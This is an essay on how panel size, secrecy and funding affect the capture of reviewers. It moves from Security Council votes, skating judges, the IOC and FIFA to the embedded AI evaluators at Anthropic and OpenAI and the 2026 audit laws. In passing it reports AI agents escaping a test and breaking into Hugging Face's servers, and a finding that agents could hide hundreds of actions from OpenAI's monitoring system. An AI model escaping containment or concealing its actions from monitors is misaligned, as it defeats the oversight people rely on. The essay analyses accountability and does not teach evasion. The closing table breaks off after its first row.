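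The timing makes it unlikely that richer or friendlier countries simply got both more aid and more seats. The analysis doesn't prove that any country changed its vote, because it compares aid with membership and not with how members voted. The larger increase in aid in important years also doesn't show exactly what dilution does. A vote matters more in those years because the decision has larger consequences and because the result may be in doubt, but only doubt about the result makes a member more likely to be pivotal.

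Yemen's case suggests that buyers also care about votes they don't need. In November 1990 Yemen voted against authorising force to remove Iraq from Kuwait. An American official told its ambassador that this would be the most expensive no vote he ever cast, and the United States then cut its aid to Yemen. But the resolution had passed with 12 votes, three more than necessary, so a briber who paid only for decisive votes would have ignored Yemen's. The United States may have wanted a more impressive majority or a warning to future members. An AI developer could also prefer a unanimous endorsement to a bare majority, and would then value each vote beyond its effect on the formal decision.

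Favours can come from someone other than the interested party. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009) studied World Bank lending to 157 countries between 1970 and 2004 in *Development aid and international politics*. Temporary members of the UN Security Council received more World Bank projects, though not larger loans. The United States is the Bank's largest shareholder, but it doesn't appear as the donor of those projects. Rules that require AI reviewers to declare money from a developer could similarly miss help from its investors or partners.

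The council grew from 11 members to 15 in 1966. If all five permanent members were in favour, a resolution needed the votes of two of the six rotating members before the change and four of the ten afterwards. A difference in the price of votes before and after 1966 would be hard to attribute to the four extra seats, because dozens of former colonies had joined the UN in the preceding years and the Cold War was changing where the United States spent its aid.

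### Figure skating after 2002

Figure skating comes closer to a test of panel size, because its governing body enlarged the panels in response to a scandal. At the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, nine judges placed a Russian pair ahead of a Canadian pair by five votes to four. The French judge told officials that the head of her national federation had pressed her to favour the Russians in return for help for a French couple in another event. She later withdrew the claim. The International Skating Union suspended her and the federation head for three years, and the Canadians received a second set of gold medals.

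The union then put 14 judges on each panel and counted the marks of nine drawn at random. Two years later it introduced a new scoring system with 12 judges, and counted the marks of nine. It also stopped revealing which judge had given which mark, so that anyone trying to trade votes couldn't check whether the other side had kept the bargain.

The random draw makes it harder to be sure of a result. Suppose that five of the nine counted marks decide an event. With the old panel, a briber could guarantee the result by winning over five judges. With 14 judges and a random draw, the chances are as follows:

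| Judges won over, out of 14 | Chance of holding at least five of the nine counted marks |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 6% |
| 6 | 24% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 8 | 76% |
| 9 | 94% |
| 10 | 100% |

The briber now needs ten judges to be certain, twice as many as before. Drawing judges at random also makes honest results depend partly on luck. John Emerson, a statistician at Yale, examined one women's event at the 2006 European Championships and found that only 50 of the 220 possible draws of nine judges from 12 would have produced the same ranking. A panel reviewing an AI release could also draw its voters at random, but this would waste the work of those left out and might reverse the panel's decision by chance.

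In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, first circulated in 2012, Zitzewitz measured how bias changed after the reform. Since he could no longer see individual judges' marks, he compared skaters' scores when the panel included a judge from their own country with their scores when it didn't. The difference grew slightly after the reform. It captures both a judge's favouritism towards her compatriots and any votes she obtains from other judges by trading.

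The larger panels should have reduced each judge's influence. If a panel's score is a simple average of the marks that count, one judge's mark has a weight of 1/9 on the old panel. With 14 judges, the mark has a 9/14 chance of counting and a weight of 1/9 when it does, for an average weight of 1/14. Each judge's effect on the score should therefore have fallen by 36%, or by 25% on a panel of 12. For the advantage to grow despite this, each judge would have to have become considerably more biased or traded more votes. The real scoring rules were more complicated than a simple average, so the exact figures are only illustrative.

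Secrecy is the most likely reason. It deters vote-buying only if the buyer can't learn how members voted, but national federations still nominated the judges, and a judge could tell her own federation how she had voted. Fans and journalists could no longer identify a judge who always favoured her compatriots, so the reform removed much of the public embarrassment.

An earlier study, Zitzewitz's *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (2006), supports this explanation by comparing figure skating with ski jumping. Judges favoured their compatriots in both sports. In ski jumping the other judges tended to compensate by marking those athletes lower, while in skating they tended to join in, as if trading votes. The international ski federation chose its Olympic judges centrally and was less likely to pick biased ones, whereas national federations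 chose the skating judges and were more likely to pick biased ones. Ski jumping used only five judges, so the smaller panels seem to have been better protected against bias.

The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because ski jumpers' scores also depend on the measured length of a jump, which leaves judges less room for favouritism. The evidence from the skating reform is also limited, because the union changed the number of judges, the random draw, the secrecy and the scoring system within about two years, and Zitzewitz could measure only their combined effect. The larger panel may have helped, but secrecy may have done more harm. The panels were back to nine judges by the 2010 Olympics, and in 2016 the union voted to publish the judges' names with their marks again.

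It would be safer for AI review panels to hide members' views from the developer until the decision and then publish them with reasons. Hiding votes from the public while a member can privately reveal them to the developer would repeat the skating union's mistake.

### The Olympic committee and Salt Lake City

The International Olympic Committee (IOC), which chooses host cities, had about ten times as many voters as a skating panel. In 1991 Salt Lake City lost the 1998 Winter Games to Nagano, Japan, by 46 votes to 42. Three members could have reversed the result by switching sides. Four years later Salt Lake City won the 2002 Games in the first round, with 54 votes out of 89.

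In late 1998 a local television station reported that the organisers had helped pay for the university education of an IOC member's daughter. Investigators later found cash, travel, medical care, jobs and scholarships for members and their families, worth more than $1 million in total. Ten IOC members resigned or were expelled, and about ten others received lesser sanctions.

If these 20 people shared the $1 million equally, each received about $50,000. The Games had a budget of more than $1 billion, so capture wasn't expensive relative to the prize, even with a large electorate. Much of the money went on favours that a rich city could easily supply and that members could call hospitality or friendship. In 2003 a federal judge acquitted the bid's two leaders, which shows how hard it can be to prove that such favours are crimes.

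Salt Lake City may not have needed the gifts to win. The ballot was secret, so nobody knows how the implicated members voted. If all ten who left had voted for the city, it would still have had a majority without them, with 44 of the remaining 79 votes. If all 20 implicated members had voted for it, it would have had 34 of the remaining 69 votes without them, one short of a majority, but its nearest rivals had only 14 each. The city may have bought more support than it needed, as the theory of rival buyers predicts, or it may have followed what it took to be the custom.

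The IOC responded in 1999 by banning members from visiting the bidding cities, creating an ethics commission and limiting its own membership to 115. It tried to cut off contact between bidders and voters rather than add more voters. Embedded AI evaluators need daily contact with the developer to do their work, so they can't be separated from it in this way, but members of a panel that only votes on their findings could be.

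Later allegations suggest that the reforms didn't end vote buying. In 2019 Sérgio Cabral, a former governor of Rio de Janeiro, told a Brazilian judge that he had arranged a payment of about $2 million to secure up to nine IOC votes for the 2016 Summer Games. He said the money went to one man, Lamine Diack, who would deliver the other votes. Diack denied it. If Cabral's account is true, the bid's backers didn't have to approach nine people, each of whom might have reported them. A large panel is much easier to capture if a few members can deliver the votes of others.

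### FIFA's votes of 2010 and what replaced them

On 2 December 2010, the executive committee of FIFA, football's world governing body, chose Russia to host the 2018 World Cup and Qatar to host the one in 2022. The committee had 24 members, but FIFA had suspended two of them after undercover reporters from the *Sunday Times* recorded them discussing money for football projects in connection with their votes. The other 22 voted in secret. Russia won in the second round with 13 votes, one more than it needed, and Qatar beat the United States by 14 to 8 in the fourth.

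American prosecutors alleged in 2020 that three members had taken bribes to vote for Qatar. They also alleged that one member had received $5 million, and another had been promised $1 million, to vote for Russia. Both countries denied buying votes. More than half of the 22 voters later faced criminal charges, bans or other disciplinary action, though often over unrelated matters.

| Vote | Voters | Votes for the winner | Members implicated | Known or alleged sums |
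| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 Winter Games (1995) | 89 | 54 | About 20 | More than $1 million in total |
| 2018 World Cup (2010) | 22 | 13 | 2 | $5 million and $1 million |
| 2022 World Cup (2010) | 22 | 14 | 3 | Amounts not specified in the charges |

A few votes can matter a great deal on a committee of this size. If the three members in the Qatar case had voted for the United States, the vote would have tied 11–11. If two of Russia's voters had chosen another bid, Russia would have had 11 votes and the contest would have gone to another round.

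The price per vote in the table is much higher at FIFA than at the IOC. This is consistent with smaller panels making each vote more valuable, but a World Cup is also a bigger prize than a Winter Olympics, and the two cases are 15 years apart. The sums may also understate the prices, because investigators may have found only part of what members received.

In FIFA's 2011 presidential election, each of the 208 national associations had a vote. At a meeting for about 25 Caribbean associations, hosts offered delegates envelopes each containing $40,000 in cash. Paying all 25, which held 12% of the votes, would have cost about $1 million. One delegate photographed the money and reported it, and the challenger, Mohamed bin Hammam, withdrew. A sports court later found too little evidence to tie the money to him.

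These votes were cheap, but the offer went to many people. If each person approached has a 10% chance of exposing it, as in the earlier example, the chance of exposure is 27% for an offer to three members of a small committee and 93% for an offer to 25 delegates.

A count of known scandals would therefore overstate how often large bodies are corrupt compared with small ones. If a company quietly captured one reviewer on a panel of three, there might be no public evidence for researchers to count. Even the Salt Lake City payments stayed hidden for more than three years after the vote.

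After the 2010 votes, FIFA gave the choice of World Cup hosts to its congress, in which every national association has one vote. In 2018 the congress chose a joint bid by the United States, Canada and Mexico over Morocco by 134 votes to 65, and FIFA published how each association had voted. No scandal on the scale of 2010 has followed. That might be because buying a majority of about 200 associations is harder, because published votes are easier to question, or because prosecutors had recently arrested several football officials. FIFA changed the electorate and the secrecy of the ballot together, so the 2018 vote isn't enough to tell which of these explanations are right.

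The next decision showed how a large electorate can lose its power without anyone bribing it. In October 2023 the 37-member FIFA Council, which had replaced the executive committee, restricted bids for the 2034 World Cup to Asia and Oceania and gave countries less than four weeks to declare interest. Only Saudi Arabia entered. In December 2024 the congress of member associations approved the Saudi bid by acclamation, together with the only bid for 2030.

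## Evaluators and boards chosen by AI companies

FIFA's council shaped the 2034 decision by limiting who could bid. AI developers can shape a review similarly, because they choose their evaluators and agree with them beforehand on what to examine. Anthropic announced its current arrangements on 15 October 2026, and OpenAI followed on 16 November. Both companies had promised to give outsiders access after OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

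### Anthropic's three tiers

METR's six-person team has the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff can share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but that it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it.

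The team's work is also hidden from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for METR's other staff to notice if the team leaves something out.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. Anthropic told Reuters that it requires new evaluators to get this approval while they learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. It will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. A new evaluator therefore has something to gain from writing a review that Anthropic likes, and Anthropic can block the review if it doesn't. But new evaluators do make mistakes, and a company that had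 no chance to correct them before publication might invite fewer evaluators.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Anthropic invited METR, whereas a regulator sends examiners whether or not the bank wants them, and this difference matters a good deal for capture.

### OpenAI's four assessors

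OpenAI's agreements are shorter and narrower. A six-person team from Apollo Research will spend four months testing four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly trying to work against its developer. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

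METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for what it does. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and both sides plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers fix problems. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

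| Evaluator | Who pays | What it can see | Limits on publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | METR's donors | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Unclear | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve the report |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Under discussion in October | Under discussion in October |
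| Apollo at OpenAI (six people) | Unclear | Agreed models, code and training data, and approved staff | OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors | Models and records from one training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Unclear | Selected models, alignment tests and results | As for METR, and nothing about internal-only models |
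| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | The internal workings of models | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but publishes some findings |

In every row, the developer chose the evaluator. Under the announced terms, evaluators can only report what they find and cannot stop a release.

Publication rights have improved since the first tests of this kind. METR tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model under confidentiality agreements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, so it asks people not to call those tests audits.

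### Several evaluators, several questions

OpenAI's four assessors mostly work on different questions, so if OpenAI wanted to hide a flaw, it might need to silence only one of them.

Apollo and METR come closest to overlapping. Apollo asks whether training rewarded subversion, and METR looks for misbehaviour in a training run. If OpenAI gives both of them access to the same run, either could reveal something that the other left out. Anthropic has also divided the work. SecureBio covers chemical and biological weapons, while METR published reviews in October and November of the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research. Dividing the work by subject helps find flaws, because a biologist and an expert on deception notice different things, but it doesn't make any one flaw harder to hide.

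After the July attack, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate what its agents had done. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* reports that the investigation was planned for two days but grew to six over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

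OpenAI also commented on the draft. In response, the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information, but the investigators said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents shaped their judgement calls in writing and redacting the report. This risk put pressure on them without anyone having to offer an inducement. The investigators stood by their findings, and nothing suggests that OpenAI captured them. But involving a second organisation gave little protection against this pressure, because both organisations were under it.

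The terms of a review can have the same effect. In another exercise that summer, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and neither organisation could independently disclose the redactions. Adding a third organisation on the same terms would have told readers no more about what was missing.

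Developers have also considered limits that would make evaluators more dependent on them. Reuters' sources described proposals to have company staff observe embedded teams and to ban evaluators from working at two companies at once. The ban would help to keep secrets, but it would leave each evaluator dependent on a single developer. Among the FDA's advisers, it was those tied to a single company who tended to favour it. The ban would also make it harder to find several evaluators for the same question, because few organisations can do the work.

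### The conditions evaluators ask for

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). By October it had more than 200 signatures. The signatories ask for five things:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, do other significant business with them or pay them according to what they find.
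2. Each company takes in several organisations across the main areas of risk, and lets them explain where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, terms and findings, subject only to time-limited redactions, and can speak directly to the company's board.
4. Companies don't retaliate against unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive such a conclusion.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, including private conversations with employees.

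The signatories include the chief executive of Transluce and employees of METR and SecureBio, whose organisations would benefit from better access and safer funding. Others, such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, have less to gain.

None of the conditions sets a number of evaluators. A company could satisfy most of the second condition with a single organisation for each area of risk, which would add expertise but no check on capture. The fourth may do more to raise the capture cost, because an evaluator who expects to lose her funding if she speaks is easier to silence.

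METR's terms at Anthropic come close to these conditions. The clearest gap is the exception for the model architecture, since the signatories would allow exceptions only for customers' and other third parties' data. OpenAI's terms fall further short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages, where an evaluator might learn what employees worry about.

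Mother Jones objects that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) OpenAI could use this power to keep out reviewers known for being difficult, though it may only want to screen people for security. In the earlier lottery of 40 experts, letting the developer strike out ten sceptics doubled the chance that a panel of five would approve a risky release. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

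Apollo agrees with part of the criticism. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, it considers employee-level access, including to records a developer might prefer to hide, necessary for a truly independent assessment. The pilot doesn't provide that level of access. OpenAI did let Apollo explain the terms and limits publicly, so readers can at least discount the results accordingly.

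OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also told Reuters that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Anthropic said that the accusation of seeking significant control over publications did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods and conclusions and decide what to publish.

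According to Reuters' sources, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, but Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October. This quick change was good for METR, but it also shows how much the terms depend on a company's decisions, which could change again just as fast.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired safety employees Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking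 too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI gives a different account. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the company as saying that an investigation found the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI has not described the misconduct in enough detail for outsiders to judge which account is right.

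The three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, urging the company to keep working with outside researchers, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR about six weeks later, although METR had proposed a much broader assessment.

Whoever is right, the dismissals could weaken outside review if employees conclude that talking to evaluators is dangerous. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones. Evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, so losing frank conversations could hurt a panel more than adding four members would help. Suppose these conversations double each evaluator's chance of finding a flaw, from 15% to 30%, and evaluators work independently.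 A panel of five that has them would miss the flaw 17% of the time, compared with 23% for a panel of nine without them.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR doesn't accept payment for assessing the risks of developers' systems, so developers can't pressure it by threatening to withhold a fee. It relies on foundations, individual donors and some government money, and it refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

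An AI company can still withhold METR's access to unreleased models, which donors can't replace as they could a lost fee. METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens (free use of their models), which METR uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody tells them so.

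The prospect of a job at an AI company is another pressure that donations don't remove. Barnes, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, explains that METR has to compete with the leading AI companies for staff. A METR evaluator could probably earn more at the company she is assessing. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn about assessors taking jobs at the companies they assess and about assessors coming to rely on repeat contracts from one company. They also point out that people who leave an AI company usually can't sell their shares in it straight away.

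Anthropic has chosen to pay its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture. It said it was paying because the work is important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The payment is in tension with Anthropic's requirement that evaluators not depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the contract, but the people who run Faculty's work for Anthropic may still want to keep it.

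An assessor has far more to lose from a quarrel than a contract fee if its owners might one day sell to the company it is assessing. thezvi mentions a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence.

### Can six people cover a laboratory?

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners whose staff rotate. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the same arrangement the best news he has seen all week, but he is praising the decision to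 let outsiders in at all, which doesn't really conflict with Krell's criticism.

Small teams have found serious problems. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In the summer exercise at OpenAI, the two researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. Neither result shows how many other problems the teams missed.

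Heavy workloads also lead evaluators to rely on AI tools. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often missing key details, wrong or overconfident. A larger team could read more of the evidence without AI.

More people from one organisation would improve coverage without adding much protection from capture. Suppose a laboratory's risk work falls into 60 areas, and each evaluator has time to examine five. Six METR employees who divide the work can cover 30 areas, and 12 can cover all 60, but in both cases METR decides what to publish. If the six extra people came from another organisation and rechecked the same 30 areas, the other 30 would remain unexamined, but a developer that wanted to hide a flaw in the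 areas examined would have to win over two organisations. Krell's complaint is a good argument for adding people from the same organisation to cover more areas, which would probably find more flaws at this stage, but it isn't about how easily a developer could win the evaluators over.

### Google, Meta and xAI

In September, executives of Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also signed the White House accord, which includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that the companies take these steps voluntarily and that evaluators have no uniform set of rules.

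Some outside review of these companies began earlier. Google and Meta took part with Anthropic and OpenAI in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company let METR examine its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which nonpublic information it could disclose. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* also covers an assessment of Meta's Muse Spark model.

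Because METR reviews four companies together, it can compare them, which a single-company panel cannot do. One company's refusal to answer a question looks worse if the other three have answered it. But this also means that much of what the public knows about all four companies depends on one organisation with fewer than 50 full-time staff. If each company formed a panel and gave METR a seat, METR would bring the same blind spots to every panel.

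### Boards that outlast a single review

A standing board can have formal power over the company, which the embedded evaluators lack. In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier set out five design questions: who the members are, what the board is responsible for, what its legal structure is, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it has. AI companies' boards differ on all five. The table describes these boards as they were in their early days.

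| Board | Members | Who appointed them | Power over a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (2023) | 5 | Anthropic, then the trustees themselves | Indirect, through directors it elects |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (from September 2024) | 4 | OpenAI's board, from among its directors | Can delay a release |
| Meta's Oversight Board (2020) | 20 | Meta and the first co-chairs | None over AI models |
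| Google's external advisory council (2019) | 8 | Google | None |

Anthropic's trustees hold no shares in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would gain the power to elect and remove a growing number of directors, and eventually a majority of the board. It also said that, as a safeguard for investors, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Investors who disliked the trustees' choices would then need to win over other investors rather than any of the trustees, which may be much easier if a decision threatens the value of everyone's shares.

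The trust also shrank soon after it began. Two of its five trustees had left by spring 2024, and for about a year there were only three. If the trust decides by simple majority, the votes needed for a decision fell from three to two without a rule change. A charter can prevent this by fixing the number of votes required, or by suspending major decisions until vacancies are filled.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the only body in the table with direct power over the release of an AI model. In September 2024, OpenAI said the committee could delay a launch until safety concerns were addressed. It had four members at the time, including its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The members are directors of the organisation they oversee, so they have a duty to it that a METR evaluator does not.

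Below the committee, OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in 2025 that the group's leadership rotates in one-year terms. Rotation can make a secret understanding harder to maintain, but it helps much less when every possible leader works for the same company.

A board with formal power may still give way to a threat. In November 2023, OpenAI's six-member board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff (95%, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*) signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and he soon returned. Many of those employees may have sincerely believed that the board was wrong, so this wasn't necessarily capture. But the pressure affected all the directors at once because it threatened the company itself, and a board of 12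 would have faced the same ultimatum.

Meta's Oversight Board is the largest of the four and the best protected from the company's managers. Meta chose the first four co-chairs, who then helped it choose the other members, and put $130 million into a separate trust to fund the board. Five-member panels prepare decisions on individual posts, and a majority of the whole board must approve them. To control a decision on the original board of 20, Meta would have needed three votes on the panel and 11 on the board. The 11 votes may be easier to win than they seem, because members who haven't studied a case are likely to defer to the five who have. Meta must follow the board's rulings on posts but not its broader policy recommendations.

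Google announced the eight members of its council on 26 March 2019. Thousands of Google employees soon signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had held a meeting. The episode shows that the number of members matters little when the company can close the whole body, though it wasn't an attempt to capture the council.

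## Auditors and expert panels set up by governments and the UN

Google could dissolve its council within days because nothing obliged it to have one. In 2026 Illinois passed a law that will require large AI developers to have yearly outside audits, and California wrote rules for such auditors. The United Nations and the European Union have also created expert panels. A developer can't abolish any of these bodies, but under the American laws it still chooses its own auditor.

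### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a market in AI oversight. A government would decide what results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete by finding better and cheaper methods. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules, and that companies left to regulate themselves aren't accountable to the public.

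Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, proposes a voluntary version of Hadfield and Clark's scheme. The government would license "independent verification organisations", and a developer certified by one would gain some protection from lawsuits. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points out that Hadfield and Clark's regulators could penalise a developer, while Fathom's organisations could only refuse to certify it, which would lose them a client.

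Both plans could create dozens of auditors, but each developer would need the approval of only one.

### What the laws of 2026 require

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026. Fathom sponsored it, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the text of the law and its earlier drafts. A state agency has until 2028 to write criteria for designating verification organisations and procedures for suspending them. No developer has to hire one of these organisations. They may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result.

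The first draft would have made a certificate a defence in court against claims for injury or damage. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit but doesn't have to treat it as conclusive. This makes a certificate less valuable, so a developer has less reason to seek an assessment and less to gain by capturing the organisation that issues the certificate.

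SB 813 also gives developers a say in the criteria. The agency must set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know which tests are practical, but if the companies got a weak standard adopted, it would affect every verification organisation, however many there were.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. According to the text on CalMatters, an auditor can't review her own work or have an interest in the company likely to impair her judgement. A firm can't assign someone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. Accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

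Earlier drafts barred an auditor from accepting work with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law only stops her from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job there while she is taking part in the audit, so she could accept an offer days after finishing.

Illinois goes further by making audits compulsory. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, a developer of the largest models must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 if its annual revenue is more than $500 million. One auditor is enough, and one person, the lead auditor, signs the report. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the findings.

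Illinois legislators argued about who would qualify as an auditor. CNHI reports that the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being one. Amendments then added qualifications. The final law requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. It doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, or stop a developer from replacing a strict one.

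The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules, such as writing a safety framework and complying with it, but doesn't certify that a model is safe. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days but may redact trade secrets and security details, as long as it describes what it removed and why. According to DLA Piper (2026), no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version. Officials might therefore be unable to tell if the developer redacted the most damaging evidence without good reason.

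The penalties are small for companies of this size. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for a developer with only $500 million in annual revenue, these are 0.2% and 0.6% of that revenue. Bad publicity might be a stronger reason to comply.

New York's RAISE Act doesn't require an audit. Latham & Watkins explain that developers only have to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them.

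The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is no more specific about the number of auditors. It commits each company to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A committee of the company's own board receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards. Shared standards would make it harder to pass off a shallow audit as thorough, but the audited companies would write them.

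| Rule | Signatures needed | Who picks and pays | Main independence rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | One a year | Developer | No financial interest either way, and no payment by result |
| California SB 813 | None | Developer, if it wants an assessment | No operational dependence, and no payment by result |
| California AB 1405 | One for each audit | Developer | No interest likely to impair judgement |
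| New York RAISE Act | None | Developer, if it uses third parties | No audit mandate |
| White House accord | One | Developer picks, payment not specified | Must be "independent", which the accord doesn't define |

### Shopping among honest auditors

None of these rules requires a second auditor's signature, so extra auditors only give the developer more choice. This can weaken scrutiny even if nobody takes a bribe. Suppose each auditor approves 20% of unsafe models by mistake and 90% of safe ones, independently of the others. If a developer can try one auditor after another and hide the refusals, an unsafe model passes as soon as one auditor mistakenly approves it.

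| Number of auditors | Unsafe model passes if any one can approve | Unsafe model passes if all must approve | Safe model passes if all must approve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 90% |
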